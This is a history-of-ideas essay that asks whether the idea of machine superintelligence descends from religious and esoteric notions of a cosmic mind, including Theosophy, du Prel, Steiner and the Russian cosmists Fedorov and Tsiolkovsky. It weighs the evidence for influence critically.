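# Esoteric and religious roots of ideas about cosmic mind and machine superintelligence

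## What do "cosmic mind" and "superintelligence" mean, and what would prove that one came from the other?

"Cosmic mind" covers any idea that a planet or the universe is, or will become, a single mind. Religious writers have taught versions of it since the nineteenth century, including the Theosophists and some of the Russian cosmists. The Theosophists, whose society began in 1875, combined spiritual evolution with Asian and Western esoteric ideas. The cosmists believed humanity's task was to conquer death and settle space. Superintelligence means a mind that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. It is discussed in the literature on computers, mostly by people who expect engineers to build it. Some historians and critics think the idea of superintelligence descends at least partly from ideas of cosmic mind.

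Their case often begins with a comparison of texts. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, forecast that intelligence would spread outward from the Earth: "Ultimately, the entire universe will become saturated with our intelligence." Fifty-eight years earlier the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, had written about the layer of thought that human minds form around the Earth. This layer, he held, "is capable of, and in process of, developing a brain of its own". (He gave the essay's date, January 1947, in a sequel, *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*.)

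The two sentences sound similar, but in context they differ in some ways. By saturation, Kurzweil means using matter and energy for computation as fully as physics allows, starting with machines that match and then surpass the human brain. Teilhard de Chardin's planetary brain consists of people. Radio, television and "astonishing electronic computers" link them and speed up their thinking, but each person in this "Brain of brains" can already reflect alone. He wrote that no single superhuman centre of consciousness had yet appeared, though he expected a focal point eventually, perhaps after several million years, whereas Kurzweil puts his great change before 2050. Still, both men treat technology as the next stage of biological evolution, and both expect it to end in thought on an enormous scale. Whether these similarities show that one idea came from the other depends on other evidence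 and on distinguishing several loosely used terms.

### The vocabulary

In the 1990s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. The definition leaves open what the intellect would run on. A superintelligence therefore need not be cosmic, since it could sit in a single building, and a planetary mind need not be superintelligent. The two ideas overlap in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge suggested that large computer networks, along with their users, might "wake up". This was one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. The others were computers that are "awake", very close links between people and computers,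 and biological improvement of the human brain.

The singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes history beyond human foresight. The word comes from mathematics, where a function such as y = 1/x grows past every limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at zero. Kurzweil uses this example but concedes that technology will not behave that way. An exponential curve such as y = 2^t gets very steep but is finite at every date, so the break he predicts is in how things will look to people with unenhanced brains. Vinge cared less about the steepness than about the arrival of minds greater than human ones, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

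An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. Bostrom laid out the steps in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009). A machine intelligence that is easy to modify (a "seed AI") makes a smarter version of itself, which uses its extra intelligence to make the next improvement. Each round goes faster than the last, so radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Bostrom also allowed for a slower transition with many competing systems, which would bring superintelligence without an explosion.

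Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of another disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. A typical example is Kurzweil's hope that people will live as long as they want. The same authors often write about both, but many people fear existential risk without wanting to become transhuman.

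Teleology is the belief that a process, such as evolution, moves toward an end that explains its course. It is easy to confuse with inevitability. Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, because every advance in automation brings economic or military advantage, and a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. His argument depends on the goals of competitors and doesn't require history to have a goal. Teilhard de Chardin, by contrast, wrote of "the purpose of Nature" and meant it literally. Kurzweil is harder to classify because he explains evolution by feedback, with each stage using the products of the last, yet calls an intelligent universe "the destiny of the universe".

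Historians of religion use "esoteric" for a family of Western traditions, such as alchemy, ritual magic and Theosophy, whose followers sought higher or hidden knowledge of the cosmos and whose teachings churches and universities mostly rejected. They don't use the term for work that is merely obscure, such as a paper on compiler design.

"Apocalyptic" comes from the Greek for unveiling. In the study of religion, it describes writings and movements that claim to reveal the hidden plan of history, usually with an approaching end of the present order, a judgement and a renewed world. In everyday speech it means "catastrophic", and mixing the two senses causes much confusion about AI. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan distinguishes an apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, from extinction, which ends that order and leaves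 a physical universe with nobody in it to value anything. By that standard, a forecast that machines will kill everyone is catastrophic but not apocalyptic. The hope that a friendly superintelligence will permanently settle all human disagreements is much closer to apocalyptic.

### Four grades of evidence

Suppose a historian wants to show that a modern writer on AI took an idea from an older religious one. The evidence comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

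1. The later writer cites or credits the earlier one.
2. Documents record a personal or institutional contact.
3. Both writers drew on a shared ancestor, such as Christian ideas of the end of history or popular science fiction.
4. The ideas resemble each other, and there is nothing more.

Vinge's paper contains a clear example of grade 1. He quotes a colleague's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann on an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, and he quotes Good on the intelligence explosion. But Vinge remarks that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, not superhuman minds. A citation also proves that an author knew the earlier work, but not quite that the idea came from it, because authors often work out an idea first and look up its predecessors later.

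Contact (grade 2) shows that an idea could have travelled. The historian Aaron French (2022), in *Parallel Metaphors in Theosophy and Transhumanism*, describes the Temple of the People, a Theosophical community that moved to Halcyon, California, in 1903. The parents of Russell and Sigurd Varian were important members. In the 1930s the brothers invented the klystron, a microwave tube, and they later founded Varian Associates, one of the companies that made the San Francisco Peninsula into Silicon Valley. So there was contact between Theosophy and the electronics industry, but inventing the klystron didn't pass on a doctrine about the future of mind. To connect Halcyon to the idea of superintelligence, a historian would have to find that doctrine in later documents, such as letters or a memoir.

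Shared ancestry (grade 3) explains a likeness between two parties when neither influenced the other. French gives a good example in a footnote. Rudolf Steiner, who left the Theosophical Society to found his own movement, anthroposophy, and the philosopher Martin Heidegger both saw modern technology as a threat to something essential in human beings. According to French, Heidegger did not get this from Steiner; both men belonged to the German Romantic tradition, which wanted to correct science and reason with spirit. For AI, the obvious shared ancestor is Christianity. Moynihan argues that monotheism did more than anything else to shape European worldviews and therefore still influences how secular people think about superintelligence. That is plausible, but it explains little about any one author, because Western writers who think superintelligence is nonsense have the same Christian ancestry.

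French's main argument rests on resemblance (grade 4). He compares Kurzweil with Helena Blavatsky, the founder of Theosophy. In her book *The Secret Doctrine* (1888), humans, animals, plants and minerals develop through seven planetary stages until all matter becomes spirit. Kurzweil describes six epochs of evolution and a universe that wakes up. French says he will sometimes point to direct influence but cares more about the parallels. That is reasonable for a study of metaphors, but it does not support a claim that Blavatsky influenced Kurzweil. French also quotes Kurzweil on machine intelligence growing inside human brains and then, after an ellipsis, on the saturated universe. The ellipsis omits six items in Kurzweil's book, on such things as pollution and virtual reality, which makes the passage look much more like a cosmology.

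Resemblance alone is weak evidence that one idea came from another. In an invented case, a schoolteacher in Lisbon writes a story in 1890 in which telegraph cables multiply until the Earth wakes up as one brain. She keeps it in a drawer. In 1930 a telephone engineer in Osaka, who reads no Portuguese, gives a talk with the same idea. Neither borrowed it. Both knew that nerves carry electrical signals and had seen maps of the cable routes, which could easily suggest the idea.

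Probability theory makes the weakness exact. After someone notices a likeness, the odds that one idea came from the other equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(likeness, if there was borrowing) / P(likeness, if there was none)

If borrowing would produce the likeness nine times in ten and independent thought six times in ten, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and a historian who gave borrowing a 20 per cent chance beforehand should now give it about 27 per cent. If the planet's brain also had seven lobes and woke on a Good Friday in both versions, the ratio would be enormous, because independent thought would almost never produce that match. Shared arbitrary details are therefore much stronger evidence of borrowing than shared big themes. But anyone who compares a hundred mystics with a hundred futurists has ten thousand pairs to pick from, and some of them will match strikingly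 by luck.

Kurzweil and Teilhard share a big theme in the passages above. In his first chapter, Kurzweil's history of the word "singularity" credits von Neumann, Good and Vinge and does not mention Teilhard. This omission is only weak evidence against a debt to Teilhard, since a history of a word doesn't list everything its author has read. On this evidence the pair is at grade 4, and raising the grade would require further documents.

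The idea of superintelligence can also be traced through secular sources. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo's *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) includes a chronology of the concept that starts in 1863, with an article the novelist Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". Writing four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, Butler observed that machines evolve far faster than living things, and concluded that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The chronology continues with Alan Turing, von Neumann, Norbert Wiener, Good and Vinge. None of its entries from 1863 to 2008 is a religious or esoteric work. Pueyo was writing about economics and had no reason to look for such works, so their absence is not decisive. But Butler's article does show that a person could get from Darwin's theory and the steam engine to the idea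 of machine supremacy without relying on mysticism.

### Origin, appeal and truth

Even if a historian found a letter proving that a modern writer took the idea of superintelligence from Teilhard, it would not explain why readers find the idea attractive or show whether it is true. Writers on AI and religion often confuse these two questions with the question of origin.

Moynihan has an example that separates them, though he uses it for another purpose. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist, wrote with anguish about the heat death of the universe, the prospect that everything will eventually run down into a cold, uniform state. That forecast came from nineteenth-century physics. Moynihan suggests that the anguish came from an old expectation that whatever is valuable must last for ever, which Russell had kept after dropping the religion. Neither origin has any bearing on whether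 the universe is running down, which physicists have to find out by measurement.

Questions about superintelligence divide in the same way. Citations and letters can help show where a writer got the idea, and interviews or surveys might explain why some people find it thrilling. Whether machines can far surpass people depends on facts about brains and computers. Vinge gave an example in 1993. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of the day could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and the singularity might never come. Teilhard's biography has no bearing on that estimate. Judging a claim true or false only by its origin is called the genetic fallacy.

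The answers can still affect how people ought to reason, because people may accept an idea too easily when it satisfies an inherited wish. Moynihan finds theological echoes on every side of the AI debate, but he still writes that the risks "are very real". He treats the echoes as a reason to distrust certain ways of framing the problem, above all the expectation that a superintelligence with the right values would bring history to a perfect and final state.

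## How did nineteenth-century spiritual movements turn evolution into the growth of mind?

After reading Darwin, Samuel Butler thought about machines, while many other Victorians thought about the soul. They could accept that life had changed over a very long time, but they found natural selection less comforting. It works because organisms vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. This process is not directed toward producing thinking beings. It can even favor losing an organ, as it did in tapeworms, which descend from animals with guts.

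Evolutionary spiritualism is a group of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century teachings that treat evolution as the progress of spirit or mind toward a higher state. Its writers accepted Darwin's long history of life but believed it had a direction.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, gave these movements their most respectable argument. By the late 1860s he was attending séances and believed the phenomena were real. In a review of 1869 and an essay of 1870, he argued that selection can only build what is useful at the time. The people he called savages had brains nearly as large as a European philosopher's, but he thought their way of life required only slightly better brains than an ape's. He concluded that selection could not have produced the surplus and that a higher intelligence must have guided human development, as breeders guide that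 of domestic animals. Before the review appeared, Darwin wrote that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child".

Wallace's premise about what people needed is the weak one. Although he had lived for years in the Amazon and the Malay Archipelago, he badly underrated how much thought it takes to track game, speak a language and keep up with allies and rivals. A brain that selection built for those purposes may also be capable of algebra, and the American philosopher Chauncey Wright made roughly this point in 1870.

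### Blavatsky's seven globes

Wallace exempted the human mind and a few bodily features from natural selection. Blavatsky, in *The Secret Doctrine*, exempted nearly everything. She presented her book as an ancient teaching that she had from hidden Masters, and she settled disputed details by printing extracts from their letters. Some of her followers had already published versions of the cosmology that she considered wrong, so she included a short summary. It goes roughly like this:

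1. Every planet has six invisible companions. The seven globes form a chain, lettered A to G. The Earth is Globe D, the most material of its chain and the only one that human senses can detect.
2. Life passes along the chain from A to G. One full passage is a Round, and a chain lasts for seven Rounds, with long rests between them.
3. In the seventh Round the globes die one after another. Each sends its energy into a new centre, where a globe of the next chain forms. The Earth's parent is the Moon, now a corpse that trails after its child.
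4. In each Round the Earth carries seven root-races, which are successive kinds of humanity.
5. The Earth takes shape during the first three Rounds, hardens in the fourth, and in the last three gradually returns to the ethereal form in which it began. Humanity does the same.

By these figures, the Earth has forty-nine root-races. Blavatsky put the turning point at the middle one, the twenty-fifth, which is the fourth race of the fourth Round. She placed present-day humanity in the next race, the fifth of that Round, so her readers were living just after matter had reached its lowest point, when spirit was beginning to climb again.

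In Blavatsky's account, the monad, a spark of the one universal spirit, passes through mineral, vegetable and animal forms before the human one. She warned readers not to picture a single monad travelling from a lump of hornblende to the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt. In minerals the spirit is still undivided, like an ocean. It begins to separate into individuals in plants and is almost fully separated in the higher animals. At the end of the ascent, she wrote, "Man tends to become a God and then — God", as does every other atom.

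In this scheme, the growth of intellect is part of the descent into matter, so a very clever civilisation could be spiritually poor. Blavatsky printed a Master's account of the four Rounds so far, in which the earliest humans are "non-intelligent but super-spiritual". By the third Round they have solid bodies, at first like those of giant apes, and are more cunning than spiritual. In the fourth, intellect develops enormously while spirituality declines. This is a problem for reading Blavatsky as a forerunner of superintelligence, because the modern idea ranks minds by what they can work out and do.

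She also distinguished three lines of evolution, spiritual, intellectual and physical, each under its own guiding spirits. Physical nature "could never evolve intelligence unaided" and made only senseless forms. In her account, higher beings supplied the mind late in the third root-race. She thus used a hierarchy of spirits to fill the gap Wallace had seen between physical evolution and the human mind.

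In her summing-up in *The Secret Doctrine*, Blavatsky granted that the fittest survive, but she took their survival as proof of design. She thought the struggle, though it looks cruel, serves "the grand end". Semi-intelligent nature spirits manipulate the forces of nature under the guidance of planetary spirits, who together form the "MIND of the Universe". This cosmic mind governs evolution from the beginning, so nobody has to build it, and machines play no part in it.

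Helena Blavatsky was annoyed that people took her for a Darwinian. She quoted a member's estimate that three-quarters of Theosophists, and outsiders too, believed that Darwinism and Theosophy "kiss one another" on human origins. She conceded that Darwin might be partly right about later details, but she reversed his main point and claimed that apes descended from early humans. In a later edition, *The Secret Doctrine, Vol. 2 of 4*, which covers human origins, opens with propositions that she describes as "in direct antagonism to Modern Science". One is that seven human groups arose at the same time in seven parts of the globe.

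It is hard to see how anyone could test this. The companion globes lie on other planes, and according to one Master no physical instrument, however perfect, will show them. Blavatsky relied on the visions of adepts, which other adepts had checked against their own. She said these further visions were obtained independently, but she gave outsiders no way to confirm this. *The Esoteric Harmony between Religion and Science* (2013), a post on a blog about American religious history, describes the same habit in another Theosophical writer, who cited scientists on the human body when they agreed with him and, when they didn't, advised them to "get better instruments and keener senses, and eventually you will".

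Blavatsky also used this timetable to explain racial differences, saying that monads had reached the human stage at different times. This made her cosmology an ugly ranking of living peoples by spiritual age, for which she had no evidence.

### From the planets to the mystics

The German philosopher Carl du Prel tried to keep much more of Darwin. In *Der Kampf ums Dasein am Himmel* ("The Struggle for Existence in the Heavens", 1874), he set out to show that Darwin's formula held for the mechanics of the stars. He sent Darwin a copy. In a friendly reply (*To Carl du Prel*, 19 May 1874), Darwin called it "quite a new light to me" that anyone should extend such a law to the inorganic world, and promised to read the essay once he had finished a book of his own. Because Darwin had not yet read the argument, his reply should not be taken as an endorsement.

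Du Prel held that the planets best placed during the formation of the solar system were the ones that survived. The astronomer Darling points out in *du Prel, Carl Freiherr (1839–1899)* that the analogy with biological evolution is false. Planets leave no offspring, so no advantage can build up over generations. Blavatsky's planetary chains do have offspring, but she did not propose selection among them. By 1880 du Prel was arguing that every cooled planet is habitable "and therefore inhabited", and that life on some of them is more advanced than on Earth.

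He then applied evolution to the mind. The Theosophist Bertram Keightley translated long passages of the argument for the London Lodge of the Theosophical Society in *A Synopsis of Baron du Prel's "Philosophie Der Mystik"* (1888). His version has four steps. An organism is conscious only of stimuli above a certain threshold. From the oyster to the human being, evolution has added senses and lowered the threshold, so that organisms perceive more of the world. There is no reason to think this process has finished, since electricity and magnetism act on people, who have no sense for them. And if consciousness doesn't take in the whole world, self-consciousness probably doesn't take in the whole self.

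Du Prel called the whole self the "transcendental subject". *From Astronomy to Transcendental Darwinism*, by the historian Sommer (2009), explains that du Prel expected it to emerge gradually into everyday awareness as evolution went on. Du Prel thought sleepwalking and hypnosis already gave glimpses of it, and that it would survive the body's death.

Du Prel is right that people sense only a small part of what surrounds them and that their knowledge of themselves is patchy. But the unobserved part of the self could simply be more brain activity, rather than a soul that builds the body and outlives it. Nor does evolution steadily widen perception; cave fish, for example, have lost their eyes. Sommer reports that du Prel's contemporaries, the philosophers Ferdinand Schiller and William James, both wondered why he relied on old mesmerists' anecdotes when the British Society for Psychical Research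 was publishing newer cases. One reason was that he couldn't read English.

Keightley's synopsis shows that Theosophists read du Prel. Du Prel also knew at least one Theosophist, Wilhelm Hübbe-Schleiden, since both belonged to the same psychological society in Munich. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer, later read both du Prel and the Theosophists.

Camille Flammarion, a French astronomer and best-selling popular writer, argued in 1862 that many worlds are inhabited. He belonged to the circle of Allan Kardec, the founder of French Spiritism, and spoke at his burial in 1869. Kardec taught that souls improve through many lives. Flammarion placed those lives on other worlds, each with creatures suited to its own conditions. In his dialogue *Lumen*, the spirit of a dead man describes some of these worlds. Astronomy could support the existence of inhabited worlds as a reasonable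 guess, but it provided no evidence about where souls go.

Richard Maurice Bucke, who ran an asylum in Ontario and was a friend of the poet Walt Whitman, limited his account of mental evolution to the Earth and offered statistics to support it. In *Cosmic Consciousness* (1901) he described three grades of mind: the simple consciousness of animals, the self-consciousness of ordinary adults, and a rare third kind in which a person directly perceives the universe as living and the soul as immortal. He believed he had briefly experienced this third kind himself in 1872. Bucke's cosmic consciousness is a state of individual people, who become aware of the cosmos without merging into a planetary brain.

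Bucke expected the faculty to spread until the whole race had it, and he tried to show that the spread had begun. He counted five of his best cases in the 1,800 years from the Buddha to Dante, or one every 360 years, and eight in the 600 years since, or one every 75, which is a 4.8-fold increase in the rate. But thirteen cases that he chose himself cannot show that a species is changing. A nineteenth-century reader knew far more about Whitman's century than about Plotinus's, and world population had also grown several times over.

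In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Henri Bergson attributed evolution to an original impulse, the *élan vital*, which pushes life to divide into many lines and to invent as it goes. One line led to the instinct of insects and another to human intelligence. Bergson rejected the idea that evolution carries out a plan. He argued that an end fixed in advance would rule out anything new, just as mechanism does. His view therefore counts against the claim that everyone in this tradition believed in teleology.

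Bergson's chief evidence was the eye. Scallops and vertebrates have eyes with similar parts, though their ancestors separated long before such eyes existed, and Bergson doubted that accidental changes could have produced the same organ twice. Biologists now attribute the similarity to natural selection, since light behaves the same way for both animals and small improvements in focusing it help both. Bergson's vital impulse explained little, and the biologist Julian Huxley joked that one might as well explain a railway engine by an *élan locomotif*, or "locomotive impulse".

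### What French shows

All these writers expected, or at least hoped, that minds would outgrow their present form. French starts his comparison of Theosophy with transhumanism from that similarity, especially the image of a person who leaves the body behind and gains a godlike intelligence. But he notes that Theosophists expect this change to come through spiritual development, with help from higher beings, while transhumanists expect it to come through technology.

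French cites sources for some of his links. He cites a memoir and an article to show that Steve Jobs, the co-founder of Apple, read *Meetings with Remarkable Men* by the esoteric teacher G. I. Gurdjieff. He also cites research showing that Gurdjieff borrowed Theosophical vocabulary to attract Russian followers, but neither link concerns machine intelligence.

The link from Gurdjieff to transhumanism is weak and rests on a metaphor. Gurdjieff taught that ordinary people are sleeping machines who can wake up only through hard work on themselves. The writer Erik Davis called him the "spiritual godfather of the Extropians", a group of the late 1980s and 1990s from which much of modern transhumanism grew, and French adopts the phrase. But French also quotes Max More, the main influence on the Extropians, who credits "the Enlightenment and the humanist perspective" when discussing the purpose of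 human enhancement. Gurdjieff also told his pupils to keep away from technology and science.

French offers a good explanation for the parallels other than borrowing. Theosophists around 1900 and transhumanists around 2000 both saw many new devices appear, and both asked what the devices would do to human beings. The parallels still show how easily people describe new machines in the language of salvation. French's best case for a historical connection is Halcyon.

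### Halcyon and the klystron

In 1898, the physician William Henry Dower and the medium Francia LaDue founded a Theosophical group called the Temple in Syracuse, New York. It was one of several factions that formed when the American branch of the Theosophical Society split after its leader's death. After moving to California, members farmed communally, ran a sanatorium and hoped for a socialist reorganisation of society. They believed that a Master named Hilarion, the patron of working scientists, guided them through the head of the community.

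Electricity had a religious meaning there. At Halcyon's opening in 1904, Dower showed visitors an X-ray machine. The hosts encouraged guests to have their hands X-rayed, according to the description of Ivey's *Radiance from Halcyon* (2013), the main history of the colony. The pictures seemed to confirm that invisible forces lay behind visible matter. Dower also treated patients with an electrical system based on the theories of Albert Abrams, a San Francisco physician whose ideas the medical profession rejected. In 1921 he told members that humanity had entered an "Age of Radiance" and that electricity was the basis of all matter.

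Russell and Sigurd Varian grew up in this community. Their parents named Russell after the Irish Theosophist poet George Russell, who wrote as Æ. The brothers worked at Stanford University, where they demonstrated the klystron in 1937 and published a description of it in 1939. George Russell Harrison, who also grew up in Halcyon, became a leading spectroscopist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

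The klystron amplifies microwaves. A beam of electrons passes through a metal cavity, where an oscillating electric field speeds some electrons up and slows others down. Further along, the fast electrons catch up with the slow ones ahead of them, so the beam reaches a second cavity in bunches, which produce a much stronger oscillation there. The device made compact high-frequency radar possible and later powered particle accelerators. By the 1950s Varian Associates was the largest maker of microwave tubes in the United States, mostly because of Cold War military orders. According to the historian Christophe Lécuyer, whom French cites, the company helped semiconductor manufacturing become established on the San Francisco Peninsula and began making semiconductors itself in the 1960s, when military purchasing changed.

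It is unclear how much of this Theosophy explains. According to the description of Ivey's book, the Theosophical synthesis of religion and science "laid the foundation" for the children's inventions. French makes the milder claim that Ivey convincingly shows a culture friendly to innovation. That is believable, since children who grow up around an X-ray machine, among adults who revere scientists, may well take to physics. But nobody has compared Halcyon with the other utopian colonies of the period, most of which produced no famous inventors, and two of Halcyon's three famous inventors were brothers.

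The klystron had more immediate causes. Sigurd had been an airline pilot and wanted a way to detect aircraft at night and through cloud. The Stanford physicist William Hansen had designed the kind of cavity it needed. Its operation does not depend on Hilarion or on electricity being a spiritual force.

Halcyon therefore establishes a fairly strong social link between Theosophy and the electronics industry, with named people, a place and a company, but it does not connect Theosophy to ideas about AI. French cites no document in which either Varian predicted thinking machines or a planetary mind, and none in which a later writer on superintelligence took such an idea from them. Business ties alone do not show that ideas about superintelligence came from Theosophy, just as the Varians' large sales to the Department of Defense do not show that those ideas came from its procurement rules.

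### Steiner's warnings

Halcyon's members had fears as well as hopes. The foreword to their collected teachings warned that selfish use of the new forces would have terrible consequences, "endangering the very existence of the planet itself". Rudolf Steiner made this kind of alarm central to his system. The son of a railway telegraph operator, he led the German branch of the Theosophical Society before founding his own society in 1913.

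Steiner taught that two opposed powers, Lucifer and Ahriman, tempt humanity, and that Christ mediates between them. Ahriman, whose name comes from Zoroastrian religion, stands for materialism, cold intellect and mechanisation. In a Berlin lecture given between 1904 and 1906, which French quotes, Steiner predicted that unless people brought spirit into their technology, a war of all against all would break out, and discoveries would turn the globe into "a kind of self-functioning electrical apparatus". In 1917, he called "the welding together of human beings with machines" a great problem for the rest of the Earth's evolution. He expected that machines carrying "a certain power of intelligence within themselves" would relieve people of work.

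In this last remark, Steiner had in mind a motor that responds to the moral quality of its operator. He went on to say that human vibrations would continue inside the machine and that the cosmos would set it in motion. French reads the remark as anticipating something like artificial intelligence, and out of context it does sound that way. Steiner's model was John Keely, a Philadelphia inventor who had claimed to run an engine on "etheric" force. Steiner assured his audience that Keely was no fraud. After Keely's death in 1898, investigators found a large steel sphere for compressed air under the floor of his laboratory. Steiner's follower Ehrenfried Pfeiffer later tried and failed to build a machine that responded to its operator's morality, and Steiner concluded that humanity was not ready for it.

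French goes further with another passage from the 1917 lectures, in which Steiner warned against experiments that would apply Darwinism to human beings, select the "fittest" and make them ever fitter. French takes this as a warning about people using Darwinism to create an AI superintelligence or a superhuman race. The interpretation about a superhuman race is fair, and given the eugenics programmes that followed, Steiner's worry was serious. But the passage is about selecting people, and French reads AI into it.

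Steiner feared that people would come to think like machines, without conscience or compassion, and would accept technical progress in place of spiritual progress. Yet he told an audience in 1914 that it would be quite wrong to resist modern technology or to withdraw from modern life in fear of Ahriman. In March 1925, the month he died, he described electricity and magnetism as a realm of "Sub-Nature" beneath the natural world. He wrote that people could live safely with them only if they rose as far above nature in spiritual knowledge as their technology had taken them below it.

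## What did the Russian cosmists teach, and were they a movement?

Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a librarian in Moscow, taught that technology had a religious purpose, which was to raise the dead. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), the provincial schoolteacher who worked out the mathematics of rocket flight, believed that perfected beings were spreading through space and ridding it of suffering. Histories usually list both men as founders of Russian cosmism. But that label came into use about 1970, long after both had died, and historians disagree about whether there was ever a movement.

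Popular writers tend to assume that the Russian cosmists were a movement. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality*, many transhumanists consider Fedorov their "founding saint", and his ideas became foundational for the scientists who began the space age.

### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov, the illegitimate son of a prince, taught history and geography in provincial schools before he became a librarian. He gave most of his modest salary to the poor and published almost nothing. He wrote on scraps of paper and the edges of newspapers, and kept some of these notes in a sack he used as a pillow. After his death, two disciples compiled *The Philosophy of the Common Task* from the notes, his letters and what he had dictated to one of them. Medzibrodszky (2014), in *N. F. Fedorov's Place in Russian Intellectual History*, points out that they edited the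 fragments heavily and chose the title themselves, although Fedorov disliked the word "philosophy". He thought philosophers should repair the world instead of observing it.

The book is rambling, but its main argument is fairly simple:

1. Death is an evil, and it has causes. People die of hunger and disease, and behind both lies their dependence on natural forces that they don't control.
2. People can learn to control those forces, so death is not inevitable.
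3. The living received their lives from their parents and did nothing to earn them. They therefore owe a debt, and they only pass it on when they have children.
4. The way to repay the debt is to give the dead their lives back.
5. This is too large a job for any one person or nation. Humanity must unite, regulate nature and use science to resurrect everyone who has ever lived.
6. The Earth has no room for all of them, so people must settle other worlds.

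Fedorov knew that readers would object to the second step because everybody dies. He replied that this is only an induction from past cases, and that death is "a condition which depends on causes". He was right up to a point, since smallpox killed people for thousands of years until vaccination ended it. But well-fed people without infections still grow old, and a thing can have causes that nobody can ever remove. Fedorov hardly considered that possibility. When a volcano devastated Martinique in 1902, he blamed the deaths on scientists' incomplete understanding of volcanoes.

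The third step relies on the Russian word *dolg*, which means both "debt" and "duty". Someone who receives a gift without asking for it may owe thanks, but doesn't usually owe the gift back. Fedorov answered that birth is the children's seizure of their parents' lives rather than a gift. This would make every living person a debtor, though few parents would describe birth that way.

Fedorov thought it immoral to make future people immortal without resurrecting the dead, though it would be much easier. Later generations would enjoy a paradise that earlier ones had suffered to build, and he wrote that "progress is the true hell" because it leaves its victims behind. His project therefore differs from a plan to cure ageing, which would help only people still alive when the cure arrives.

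Fedorov was a Christian, but he did not want people to wait for God to raise the dead. Russian distinguishes the rising of the dead, as at Easter (*voskresenie*), from the act of raising them (*voskreshenie*), and Fedorov insisted on the second. Theologians have since disagreed about how religious his plan was. Georges Florovsky thought one could remove God from it and nothing would change. Vasily Zenkovsky believed its roots were truly Christian but found Fedorov's trust in human reason naive.

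The historian Asif Siddiqi (2016), in a chapter of *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe*, explains that Fedorov expected expeditions to the Moon, the planets and the stars to collect the scattered particles of the dead. Before that, he expected people to learn to control the weather and steer the Earth like a ship. He also suggested keeping a balloon aloft to invite everyone to think about a way into the heavens.

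Collecting a dead person's particles would not be enough to rebuild that person, even if someone could do it. Over the centuries the same atom may belong to several people, and it could not be returned to all of them. The original atoms are also unnecessary, because in modern physics any two carbon atoms in the same state are interchangeable. Rebuilding a person would require knowing how the atoms were arranged, and that information seems to be lost for nearly everyone who has died.

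Fedorov's plan also raises a moral difficulty because it requires everyone to take part, including people who would rather do something else. Siddiqi says it can be read as "distinctly totalitarian". The plan also assumes that the dead would want to return.

A few months before he died, Fedorov wrote that "through us, through conscious beings, nature reaches complete consciousness". This is the closest he comes to the idea of a cosmic mind, and it sounds much like Kurzweil's universe that wakes up. In Fedorov's version, however, nature becomes conscious because human beings understand and govern it. Siddiqi's account of his technical plans covers weather, balloons and a steerable planet, but no thinking machine. Such a machine would not have fitted his argument very well, because he gave children the duty of resurrecting their parents, and a machine that did this without them would leave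 the duty unfulfilled. Fedorov also wanted every person restored to life, whereas many forecasts of superintelligence have something else replace humanity.

### Tsiolkovsky's immortal atoms

Tsiolkovsky was nearly deaf and largely self-taught. In 1903, while teaching in the town of Kaluga, he published equations showing that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach space. He wrote much more about philosophy than about rockets and aircraft. According to Siddiqi, he published 68 philosophical works in his lifetime. Many were booklets he paid for himself.

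Tsiolkovsky's system starts from panpsychism, the view that all matter has some kind of mental life. In e-flux's translation of *Theorems of Life*, he writes that "the simplest spirit is an atom." According to the historian Michael Hagemeister (2012), in *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, Tsiolkovsky held that an atom sleeps without dreams in a stone, begins to feel in a plant or an animal, and becomes conscious in an advanced brain. When the animal dies, the atom goes back to sleep and notices nothing until it enters another living body, perhaps millions of years later. Because the atom experiences one life directly after another, Tsiolkovsky (1928) could call death "one of the illusions of the weak human mind" in *The Will of the Universe*.

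Even if atoms could feel, this would be little comfort to people. An atom keeps no memory of the person it was part of, so nobody survives in any sense that most people care about. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky, who admired Tsiolkovsky's booklets, made this objection. Tsiolkovsky seems to have found consolation in the doctrine, however. Several of his children died young, two of them by suicide, and Siddiqi thinks the philosophy largely explains his surprising lack of sorrow.

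*The Will of the Universe* also argues that the cosmos is good. Tsiolkovsky reasoned that human will depends on the brain, and the universe produced the brain, so whatever people want is what the universe wants. He compared people to characters in a film, who seem to act freely although everything they do is already on the reel. He then judged the universe's will by its results. On Earth these include disease, prisons, wars and earthquakes, which suggest a rather stupid creature. But he reckoned that at least a million billion planets were suitable for advanced life, and that intelligent beings must have matured on some of them long ago. They would have travelled to other worlds, removed the primitive life there and settled their own descendants. Nearly every inhabited planet would therefore be happy from the start, and only a few, such as the Earth, would go through the misery of evolution.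 He concluded that the cosmos as a whole is "like the kindest and most intelligent animal".

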